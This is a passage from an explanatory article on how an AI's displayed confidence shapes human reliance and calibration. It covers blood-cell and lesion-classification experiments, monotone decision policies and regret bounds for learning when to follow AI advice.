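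This doesn't show that good uncertainty scores are useless. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's scores unadjusted, and such scores are often overconfident about wrong answers. They also computed the scores differently for each display, so the results can't separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the scoring method. The experiment does show that people changed how much they checked even though the display didn't lead to better answers.

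### A miscalibrated display that teaches

Confidence displays can also affect how people judge cases after they stop using the AI. In the preregistered experiment *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 cells with feedback on the correct answer, then 100 with an AI's prediction shown after each judgment, then 180 with no help.

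The AI was about 94% accurate for every group. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0 or 1, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Only the group that saw the original probabilities became better calibrated. That group's calibration error, the squared gap from the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups hardly changed.

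The participants started out far too certain, and the cautious display lowered their certainty without teaching them which cells deserved more doubt. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points in all three groups, and a separate analysis found no extra improvement in how the cautious group distributed its certainty among the cells. In classifier terms, their calibration improved but their ranking did not. All testing took place in one session, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts.

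The result does not support showing doctors understated confidence while they make decisions. In the city experiment, an underconfident AI led people to reject correct advice. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more certain than it was. The best confidence display for making decisions may therefore be the wrong one for training. The experiment's report recommends disclosing any adjustment made for teaching.

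### Is a roughly monotone signal better than none?

People tend to rely more on confident predictions, whether or not they should. One defense of the usual advice is that a score doesn't need perfect monotonic reliability, let alone alignment with every user, to be worth following. For example, the best monotone rule gets 66 of the 100 lesions right, compared with 54 for the doctor alone, and reversing the rule for doubted lesions would add only two more.

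Ignoring the AI is a monotone policy, as long as the user's decision never goes down as their own confidence goes up. The best monotone policy therefore never does worse than the user alone if the user's confidence is at least in the right order.

That guarantee covers only the best monotone policy, which the user still has to find. A doctor who calls a lesion malignant whenever their own or the AI's confidence is high also follows a monotone policy, but gets only 48 of the 100 right, fewer than without the AI. The benefit also varies between cases. For the 20 lesions that the doctor doubts, the best monotone policy amounts to ignoring the AI. Doing so gets 12 right, while following the AI's label gets only 6 right. A doctor who disagrees with the classifier, unlike one with no opinion, should therefore want to know how often it has been right in past disagreements.

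Good decision rules are easier to learn if the signal is roughly monotone. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures regret, the total utility that a learner loses compared with the best policy over T decisions. With |H| levels of user confidence and |B| levels of AI confidence, any learner's regret grows at least in proportion to √(|H| · |B| · T) on some problem. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to the order of √(|H| · T · log T), however many confidence levels the AI has. In the card game, which has four user levels and 13 AI levels, the learner then needs only four thresholds instead of a separate decision for each of the 52 combinations.

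Corvelo Benz and colleagues then ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, none of which had perfect alignment. Some algorithms assumed that the chance of a positive outcome rises with AI confidence at each level of the user's confidence. In every task except the income task, these lost less than an algorithm that learned each combination of user and AI confidence separately. The assumption only needed to be approximately true for them to do better. In the income task it was not, and making it increased their losses.

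The learners were algorithms that received the true outcome after every decision, whatever they decided. A doctor who sends patients home because the classifier was confident may never learn which of those predictions were wrong. To find out whether low uncertainty justifies that trust, the clinic would have to follow up a random sample of the patients it sent home.
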